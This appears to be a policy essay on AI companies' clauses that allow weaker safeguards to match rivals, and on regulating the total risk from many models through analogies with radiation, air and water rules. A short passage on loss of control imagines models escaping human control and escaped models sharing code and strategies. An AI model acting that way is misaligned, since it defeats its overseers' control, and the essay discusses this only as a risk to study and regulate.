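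The second judgement is that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss measures its developer took before release. Two companies can also get equally good results with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that it makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, so it is hard to see how it could "rigorously confirm" that they are lower. Companies have sometimes evaluated one another's models, and doing so regularly would help.

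Finally, the company has to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It would need to define "meaningful" and work out how far it could reduce each safeguard before exceeding that threshold, but no framework explains how to do this.

If a company relies on three judgements and is 80% sure of each, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, assuming the possible errors are independent. The errors may also favour the company, since it has a commercial reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors'.

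### When misuse risk would stay the same

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same, though they don't claim the list is complete. Attackers must know about the rival's less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two conditions questionable. An attacker may not know which model is most dangerous and may use the best-known one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing equipment and technical skill. They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either alone.

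The ten groups show how much each condition matters. The table assumes that the rival's model has no safeguards, that strict safeguards on the first developer's model stop every group from getting help from it, and that a group with help from one model has a 3% chance of success. Where combining the two models helps, it raises the chance to 4%.

| Situation | Deaths a year with strict safeguards | Deaths a year without them | Difference |
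|---|---|---|---|
| All ten groups can use the rival's model, and combining models doesn't help | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Four groups don't know about the rival's model or can't use it | 220 | 300 | 80 |
| All ten can use the rival's model, and combining models helps | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| Four can't use the rival's model, and combining models helps the other six | 220 | 360 | 140 |

The companies' reasoning holds only in the first row. In the second, the safeguards still protect against the four groups that have no alternative. In the third, every group has an alternative, but removing the safeguards gives each a second tool. All three increases exceed the earlier example's limit of 20 additional deaths a year.

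### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker may choose between two models, but most people harmed by accident were using the one they had. Williams and colleagues give as examples models that offer harmful health advice, assist a suicide attempt or worsen someone's mental health. These harms grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

Suppose that each year one user in ten million comes to serious harm under weak safeguards, and one in 100 million under strong ones. A rival with weak safeguards has 100 million users, so ten of them are harmed each year. A second company with strong safeguards has 400 million users, of whom four are harmed. If the second company weakens its safeguards to the rival's level, 40 of its users are harmed instead of four, and the total across both companies rises from 14 to 50, even though its safeguards are no weaker than the rival's.

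The risk of losing control also adds up across models, as the risk of accidents does across the two virus laboratories in the earlier example. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. If the second developer's safeguards cut its model's chance to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to about 1.1%. Those safeguards remove most of the risk the second model would add, even though the first model is no safer.

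The two models' failures may not be independent. If both have the same flaw, they might fail in the same circumstances, and the combined chance would be closer to 1%. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, so two escapes could do more than twice the harm of one. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, but neither is a reason to think that a second poorly controlled model would be harmless because one already exists.

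### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall across the industry. One is a race to the bottom, in which one company weakens its safeguards and others quickly follow. Suppose attackers are spread evenly across five companies' models and don't switch, and each company's safeguards stop 90% of the attackers using its model. If one company's safeguards weaken to stop only 50%, the share of all attackers who get help rises from 10% to 18%. If the other four then weaken theirs to 51%, each staying just above the first, the share rises to about 49%. The four followers together add about 31 percentage points, compared with 8 from the first company.

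If all the attackers had switched at once to the model with the weakest safeguards, half of them would have got help before any other developer lowered its own. The other developers would then have added almost no risk by lowering theirs. The case for matching a rival's weaker safeguards therefore depends heavily on how easily attackers can switch models.

Standards could also fall through small reductions that add up, as in the earlier example of ten releases. Williams and colleagues think both kinds of erosion are plausible unless a government or another body intervenes.

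A company may start the process without using a competitor clause itself. Under its 2025 framework, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its highest threshold. That may make Meta more willing to release a model with weaker safeguards, and companies that compare themselves with Meta could then lower theirs.

### Staying stricter and disclosing the change

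OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work if companies could measure one another's safeguards accurately, because two companies cannot each be stricter than the other. The weakest developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, but they would not push one another below that developer's level.

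Measurement errors can undermine a promise to stay stricter than a competitor. Suppose that two companies' safeguards each stop 90% of attackers, but that each company underestimates the other's by five percentage points and aims to stay one point above its estimate. The first company thinks the second stops 85% and lowers its own figure to 86%. The second then thinks the first stops 81% and goes down to 82%. After five such moves, each made by a company that believed it would still be the stricter one, one company is at 70%, and the share of attackers who get past its safeguards has tripled from 10% to 30%.

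Public disclosure would help outsiders notice such errors, particularly if both companies published comparable test results. It would also give governments and customers a chance to object. But when a company announces weaker safeguards, every other developer learns that standards have fallen, and those with similar clauses could cite the announcement as a reason to lower their own. A disclosure rule would be safer if a company had to publish its reasons and wait for an outside review before weakening its safeguards.

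### Whether restraint hands the lead to others

Anthropic's broader defence is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extends the argument to countries. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He still wants developers to slow down, and he proposes legislation with speed limits and outside evaluators.

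In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees about pausing. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. So he also accepts that a rival's conduct can justify going ahead, but only after a serious attempt to change it.

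The argument about losing the lead applies more strongly to pauses than to safeguards on a finished model. A company that stops training loses time directly, whereas one that keeps its filters and monitoring may lose some customers and pay more for computing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, which is a real expense but would not obviously make a company lose its lead. A developer that cites competition as a reason to weaken a particular safeguard should therefore have to show how much that safeguard slows it down.

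In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but he also believes that companies can compete on safety. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival loses some of its appeal and reduces the pressure on its rival to improve. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

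### What law and transport safety allow

Williams and colleagues write that the EU's Code of Practice appears to let a developer compare its model with open-weight models when deciding on security (Commitment 6). They find it less clear whether a developer may use a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures, such as refusals and filters (Commitment 5). Markus Anderljung, a co-author, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the uncertainty probably comes from the text rather than a careless reading.

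A company that weakens its safeguards to match a rival's could also face lawsuits. If it had recognised a risk and added safeguards against it, it will have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 policy defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". If two rival models could each have enabled the same attack, that definition might cover neither.

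By contrast, European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Suppose three equally capable AI models have safeguards that stop 95%, 90% and 60% of attackers. If the best of them counts as the state of the art, a fourth model would have to stop at least 95% under GAMAB. Under OpenAI's third condition, 61% could be enough if the fourth model were compared with the weakest.

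The analogy with transport has limits. GAMAB would not help with the first model to have a dangerous ability, because there would be nothing to compare it with. It also doesn't limit the number of systems, and 20 equally safe models could together cause more accidents than one. And attackers, unlike train passengers, look for the least safe option, so a strict rule for new models would do less good while an old, poorly protected one remained available. But GAMAB is a better guide than the competitor clauses for accidents and loss of control, because a second model adds to those risks whatever the first one does.

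### Whether any company has used its clause

No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change and is not known to have announced one. In its known decisions in 2026, it instead tightened its controls on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

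For the other four companies, the lack of a known case is weaker evidence. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from their frameworks contain no promise to announce a change, and a company that counts rivals' models in its baseline could conclude that its own model never reached the threshold. Anthropic would have to disclose its reasoning in its Risk Reports, but it publishes these every three to six months, so outsiders might not learn of such a decision until after the release.

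## Limits when the total risk is already high

Suppose that people will tolerate a 1% chance each year of some catastrophe, but the background risk is already 3%. Ten developers each want to release a model that would add 0.2 percentage points. If a regulator lets each release add up to 0.25 points, all ten pass and the total reaches 5%. (If the risks are independent, the exact figure is about 4.9%.)

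The regulator could instead set a total limit and forbid every release while the risk is above 1%. That would stop the increase, but the risk would stay at 3%, three times what people tolerate. The rule would also treat a model that adds 0.001 percentage points like one that adds 0.2. It would even block a model that helped defenders enough to lower the risk to 2.9%.

Developers acknowledge that no single company controls the total risk. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote. A regulator choosing between these two rules, or looking for a better one, has to know how much harm one more release adds when people already have many models.

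### How much one more release adds

Each release may add less harm than the one before if attackers can already choose between similar models, because another model gives them little help they couldn't already get. Harm may instead rise in proportion to the number of releases when each model might escape human control.

Finally, each release may add more than the one before because defences are close to overload. Suppose that a security team can handle 100 incidents a month and that incidents arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from report to resolution, in months, is:

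1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With 50 incidents a month, this is about 0.6 days (a fiftieth of a month), and five more incidents add less than two hours. With 90 a month, it is three days, and five more double it to six.

The table shows an invented version of each pattern. Starting from 3%, all three reach about 5% after ten releases.

| Release | Points added if access is saturating | If harm is proportional | If defences are overloading |
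|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Fifth | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Eighth | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Tenth | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A limit of 0.25 points per release has a different effect in each column. If access is saturating, every release fails, because after each rejection the next applicant would still be the first to release such a model. The risk stays at 3%. If harm is proportional, all ten pass. If defences are overloading, eight pass and the risk stops at about 3.5%, but only if the regulator reassesses the risk after each release. If it assessed all ten applications at the start, each would seem to add 0.002 points, so all ten would pass and the total would reach 5%.

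### Evidence for each pattern

When a developer closes the account of someone who is misusing its model, investigators could record whether that person switches to another model and carries on. If nearly everyone does, access is probably close to saturated. Researchers could also run a trial in which one group attempts a task with all the existing models and another attempts it with those models plus the new one. Equal results would suggest the new model adds little for that task.

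To check for overload, a regulator would need records of how long organisations take to install security fixes, how long victims wait for help and how many cases investigators drop. If the number of attacks rises by 10% and waiting times double, defences are near their limit. If harm were proportional to use, the number of serious failures per million hours of use would stay about the same as developers released more models.

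Cyberattacks offer the best chance of finding out. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, expect attackers with AI to exploit weak systems before hardened ones, so smaller harms should give some warning of larger ones. Organisations already report many attacks, but the reports cover only part of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Those losses are about 3% of the $500 billion estimate for global cybercrime, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the FBI's isn't a worldwide count and the larger one includes spending on defence. There are too few biological attacks to show any pattern.

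These patterns can occur together. Criminals may already have all the help with phishing that they can use, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software are struggling to fix the flaws AI systems find. A new model could greatly increase the risk of a major breach even if it added almost nothing to fraud. A developer that claims access is saturated should therefore have to support the claim separately for each kind of harm.

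If defences are near overload, the timing of releases matters as well as their number. Suppose each release causes a one-off burst of 60 extra incidents, and the security team can clear ten more incidents a month than normally arrive. One burst takes six months to clear. Two releases in the same week leave a backlog that lasts a year, but if they are a year apart, the first backlog is gone before the second begins. A regulator could therefore require a gap between releases, though this would not reduce a risk to which each release adds the same amount whenever it happens.

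### Radiation limits that leave out the background

A strict limit on total radiation exposure would never have worked, because natural exposure is already higher than the public limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. The average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources, according to ICRPaedia's *Sources of Radiation Exposure*. NCRP, a US radiation protection council, put the American average at 3.1 mSv in 2006, and Public Health England's *Ionising radiation exposure of the UK population* gives about 2.3 mSv for 2010. The public limit is workable because it applies only to the dose that regulated activities add.

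According to a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), regulators exclude exposure they cannot control, such as cosmic rays at ground level and the potassium in people's bodies. They deal separately with existing radiation that people can reduce, such as radon in houses. For these sources, governments set reference levels and look for worthwhile ways to bring exposure below them.

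US law applies the 1 mSv limit to each licence holder separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dose limits for individual members of the public* counts only the dose "from the licensed operation", so someone living near three licensed sites could receive 0.9 mSv from each, or 2.7 mSv in total, without any site breaking this limit. Two other rules partly address this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may restrict releases further to reduce the collective dose, and a separate federal standard for the uranium fuel cycle covers the combined dose from nuclear power plants and fuel facilities. Few people live near several licensed sites, but a misused AI model from any developer could harm anyone.

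England keeps the 1 mSv limit and adds lower limits for each source and site. The government guidance *Radiological protection of people and the environment* (2024) sets planning limits of 0.3 mSv a year from a new source and 0.5 mSv a year from a single site. Three new sources on separate sites could give a person 0.9 mSv a year, which is within the 1 mSv limit. A fourth could raise this to 1.2 mSv, so officials still have to check the total.

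An AI regulator could copy this approach by letting all new releases together add at most one percentage point of risk, and each developer at most 0.1 points. The ten developers would have to halve the risk they had planned to add, and total risk would rise to 4% instead of 5%.

However, the analogy fails over what counts as background, because AI developers created much of the AI risk that now exists, whereas nuclear companies didn't create cosmic rays. If the regulator treated each previous year's models as background, the total risk could keep growing. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose a fixed date and count the risk from every model released since then for as long as people use it.

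Radiation is also much easier to measure. According to the NRC, a US licence holder can comply with the dose limit by measuring or calculating the dose to the person likely to receive the most. The resulting cancers are harder to detect, because about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), David Brenner of Columbia University describes the problem as finding "a very small increase in cancer risk over a very large background". Regulators avoid this problem by limiting the dose. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the number of people with unmonitored access to a model above a certain ability. A regulator could count those people more easily than extra deaths, but nobody knows how many deaths to expect for each additional person with access.

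### Small releases and the duty to go below the limit

A limit on each source keeps the total low only if most sources stay well below that limit, so the IAEA, like the ICRP, expects operators to go below it where they reasonably can. If each of the ten AI developers used its full allowance of 0.25 points instead of 0.2, the total would be 5.5%.

The US may soon drop this duty. In July the NRC (2026) proposed keeping its dose limits but removing the requirement to make doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the requirement to telling drivers to stay under 55 miles an hour and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public. Texas Public Radio reports that the change could take effect early in 2027.

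Nieh has a point about vagueness, and an AI developer told to make risk as low as reasonably achievable would face the same uncertainty. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the NRC is keeping the linear no-threshold model, so the agency still assumes that doses below the limit do some harm, which adds up when several sources expose the same person.

Radiation rules also show how to treat a release that adds almost no risk. Under the IAEA's guide, regulators can exempt a source if nobody is likely to receive more than about 0.01 mSv a year from it, a hundredth of the public limit. Even in an unlikely accident, the source must not give anyone more than 1 mSv. An AI regulator could similarly exempt a model that adds less than 0.01 points, unless it also carries a small chance of doing enormous harm.

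Exempt models could still use up the whole one-point allowance if 100 of them added 0.01 points each, and SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from only nine companies. Most exempt models would probably add far less than 0.01 points, but the regulator would need to keep a running total and lower the exemption level if the number grew.

### Offsets in areas with polluted air

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build or expand a large plant in an area that already fails a national air standard must secure reductions from other sources, known as offsets. For the pollutants that form ozone, the requirement rises with how badly the area fails, from 1.1 tons of reductions for every new ton to generally 1.5 in the worst areas. The plant must also meet the lowest emission rate achievable for its type.

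A plant that emits 100 tons a year in one of the worst areas therefore needs reductions of 150 tons, so total emissions fall by 50 tons. With the same ratio, an AI developer whose model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk would have to remove 0.3 points elsewhere. Developers could keep releasing models while the total risk fell from 3% to 2% after ten such releases, and to the tolerated 1% after ten more.

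Air regulators require each reduction to be surplus (more than the law already requires), permanent, measurable and enforceable. The reduction must also be in a matching pollutant, so a company can't offset emissions that form ozone by cutting lead. An AI regulator would likewise have to keep risks separate, because fewer cyberattacks don't make up for a higher chance of a pandemic.

The system has weaknesses even for air. Plants below a certain size don't need offsets, so many small ones can raise the total. Existing polluters also own the reductions that newcomers need, so a company with dirty old equipment has more to sell than one that cleaned up early. AI developers might similarly put off adding safeguards until another company paid them to.

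### Whether AI developers could produce real offsets

A developer's simplest offset would be to withdraw an older model or improve its safeguards. If the old model adds 0.3 points and its replacement adds 0.2, the total falls by 0.1. Anyone can check whether a closed model is still on sale. Developers of open-weight models can't offset risk this way.

Developers might also claim an offset for fixing software flaws before release, or for giving defenders early access to a new model, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of a project on limiting the risk of relying on AI systems, lists three questions from carbon markets that apply here: would the improvement have happened anyway, will it last, and can anybody verify it?

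Anterola and colleagues mention that an AI system found 203 zero-day flaws in open-source software. The first question matters here because nobody can tell from that number how many attacks the discoveries prevented. Suppose a developer fixes 200 flaws before releasing a model. Attackers would have exploited 20 of them, but the software's maintainers would have fixed half of those in time anyway, which leaves ten. If 80% of the affected systems install the fixes, the benefit is equivalent to fixing eight flaws on every affected system. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes systems that haven't installed it easier to attack.

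The regulator also has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If the developer fixes flaws that its own model would have helped attackers find, the fixes may cut the release's added risk from 0.2 points to 0.1, but they can't also offset the remaining 0.1. Only reductions in risk from other sources should count as offsets.

A fix is a one-time improvement whose benefit may not last, while a released model can add risk every year. Suppose a model adds 0.2 points of risk every year. A set of fixes lowers the risk by 0.3 points in the first year, but that benefit halves each year as companies install new software with new flaws.

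| Year | Added by the model | Removed by the fixes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.075 | +0.125 |

The release appears to reduce risk if the regulator looks only at the first year. Over three years, the model adds more risk than the fixes remove. To keep the 1.5 ratio, the developer would have to produce new reductions every year.

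Some parts of the claim can be checked. An independent tester can try the original attack again to see whether the fix stops it, and researchers can scan the internet to estimate how many systems have installed the fix. To measure how early access affects attacks, a regulator could choose at random which organisations get access first and compare how many in each group suffer a breach. If 4% of organisations normally suffer a breach in six months and early access cuts this to 3%, the trial would need about 5,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There might not be that many hospitals or power companies willing to take part, and attackers might have a better model by the time the results came in.

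Offsets are much less suitable for biological risk, because their effect is hard to measure and people can't undo a catastrophe. A developer could pay for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but attacks are too rare to show how much this helped. If an assessor credited the developer with removing 0.3 points when the true figure was 0.03, a release that added 0.2 points would raise the total by 0.17, even though the regulator had recorded a fall of 0.1.

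### Pollution budgets for rivers and lakes

US water law requires states to work out how much of a pollutant a river or lake can take if it fails a water quality standard. The result is the total maximum daily load, which the state divides as follows:

total load = permitted pipes + runoff and natural background + margin of safety

Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. If 30 kilograms come from natural sources and 40 from farms, and the state keeps 10 as a margin of safety, 20 are left for factories and sewage works. If those plants discharge 35 kilograms, the state has to tighten their permits.

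The same sum shows why the ten developers have no room to add risk. The tolerated total is 1% and the background alone is 3%, so the total is exceeded by two percentage points before anyone releases a model. The radiation limit leaves this excess out, but a water budget requires the state to plan how to reduce pollution from existing sources as well as how to control new ones.

The margin of safety covers uncertainty about how discharges affect water quality. For AI, its size would depend on whether the developers' estimates are wrong for the same reasons. Suppose each of the ten developers' estimates of added risk has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the sum is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16 points, and a 95% margin is 0.26 points. If all ten use the same test and it misses the same danger in every model, their errors add up and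 the margin has to be 0.82 points, most of the 1% total. A regulator could reduce the shared error by having different teams test the models with different methods.

Suppose a government managed to cut the background to 0.5% and the errors were independent. The amount left for new releases would be:

1 − 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24 points

Each of the ten developers could add 0.024 points, about an eighth of what it had planned.

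The main weakness of water budgets is runoff. Factories need federal permits for their pipes, but most farms don't need one for the fertiliser that rain washes off their fields. A state may therefore assign farms a smaller share but have no federal permit to enforce it with. Open-weight models already in circulation are even harder to handle, because a regulator can include their risk in the budget but can't reduce it by ordering their developers to act. The cuts would then fall mostly on closed models and on developers that haven't released anything yet, whether or not they caused the problem.

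### Dividing a limit among developers

Suppose the regulator lets all new models together add one point, but the ten developers still want to add 0.2 each, or two points in total. Delegation Risk Framework compares several ways to divide a budget of this kind, and the table adds a first-come rule.

| Method | Who gets the one point | Effect on newcomers | Effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
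| Equal shares | Each developer gets 0.1 | They get a share, and everyone else's shrinks | They get the same share, though an open release may use more of it |
| Past use | Companies with the most use so far get the most | They start with nothing | Regulators have trouble counting past use of downloaded models |
| Auction | The highest bidders | They can enter if they have enough money | They may struggle to pay for a model they give away |
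| First come | The first five to apply get 0.2 each | They have to wait for someone to withdraw a model | Early releases can use up the limit permanently |

First come, first served is probably the worst choice for safety, because it rewards developers for finishing quickly, which encourages them to shorten their tests. Dividing the limit by past use is politically easier, since the largest companies lose least, but it rewards those that created most of the existing risk. A regulator could start with past use and move gradually to equal shares. A company with 40% of the market would then begin with 0.4 points and eventually drop to 0.1, and newcomers would know by what date they could expect fair treatment.

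Equal shares are simple, but they give companies a reason to split up. A developer that creates a second company could claim a second share, so the regulator would have to treat companies under common control as one.

Trading can reduce the cost of any of these divisions. Suppose two developers are each allowed to add 0.1 points of risk, but each wants to release a model that would add 0.2. The first can cut its risk by 0.1 points for every $5 million it spends, while the second has to spend $50 million. If each makes its own cut, they spend $55 million. If the first developer removes all 0.2 points for $10 million and sells its share to the second, the total risk is the same and they save $45 million. But the regulator has to measure both developers' risk accurately. Otherwise, a developer could underestimate its risk and have more to sell.

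Open-weight developers face two difficulties under a total limit. With the exposure factor that Anterola and colleagues use for open weights, a model that uses 0.2 points as a closed service would use 0.4. The developer also can't free up those points by withdrawing the model. Under a first-come rule, two such releases would take up 0.8 of a one-point limit for as long as people found the models useful.

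Charging open-weight developers for those later years would be reasonable, but it could end free releases by universities and small companies. Their models also have benefits, for instance to researchers who study safeguards. Caputo and colleagues think regulators should eventually weigh benefits against risks, but consider benefits even harder to measure than risks. A charge based on the exposure factor of two would also need much better evidence.

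### Who could measure and enforce a total limit

Caputo and colleagues drew their conclusions from a meeting of experts in government, industry, academia and civil society. They point out that researchers mostly discuss one company's risk management at a time, while society accepts the risk from all companies together. They want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies would test their own models, and public bodies such as AI security institutes would supply information about malicious groups, because companies have trouble collecting it.

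Caputo and colleagues propose a risk budget that applies to one system at a time. A developer estimates the chance of a given amount of harm, then chooses from a menu of safeguards until the risk is acceptable. In an example with arbitrary numbers, a new refusal technique costs $500,000 and cuts the dangerous help people can get from a model by 10%. The developer can use a cheaper safeguard if it works as well, and outside auditors can check the result. Caputo and colleagues accept that, while the methods are immature, a regulator might do better to require particular safeguards, especially security against theft of the weights.

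This would help with the calculation, but ten systems that each met their own budget could still bring the total to 5%. Delegation Risk Framework starts from the total instead. A government would set an acceptable level for all AI systems and divide it among sectors, then organisations, then individual systems. The paper also suggests that organisations reduce their internal limits by 10% a year. If a government applied the same rate to the 3% total, the total would take 11 years to fall below 1%, even if the government could reduce every part of the background risk.

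The proposal is untested, and AI risk is harder to measure than carbon emissions. Sensors or fuel records show how much carbon dioxide a power station emits. For AI, assessors would have to rely on tests that miss some abilities, companies' own claims, and incident reports that arrive after the harm. It is also unclear who should account for the risk if one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third sells access.

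Risks can also change after the regulator has divided the limit. Suppose someone finds a way around the safeguards on all ten models, raising each one's added risk from 0.2 points to 0.3. The total goes from 5% to 6% without a new release. Caputo and colleagues would reassess existing systems when the threats change and require new safeguards where needed. Under a total limit, the regulator would also need a rule, agreed before the emergency, for who has to reduce risk first.

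No government can enforce a total limit on developers outside its jurisdiction. For radiation that crosses a border, the IAEA's guide requires the government responsible for the source to assess its effects abroad and arrange to exchange information with the affected country. An equivalent rule for AI would require China to assess what people in the United States could do with DeepSeek's models, and the United States to assess what people abroad could do with its own companies' models.

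Without such an agreement, a country that counts all the risk to its population can quickly reach its limit. Suppose four of the ten developers are abroad and add 0.8 points between them. The six domestic developers have 0.2 points left to share, or about 0.03 each. If a fifth foreign developer then releases a model that adds 0.2 points, the domestic developers can't add any risk without exceeding the limit.
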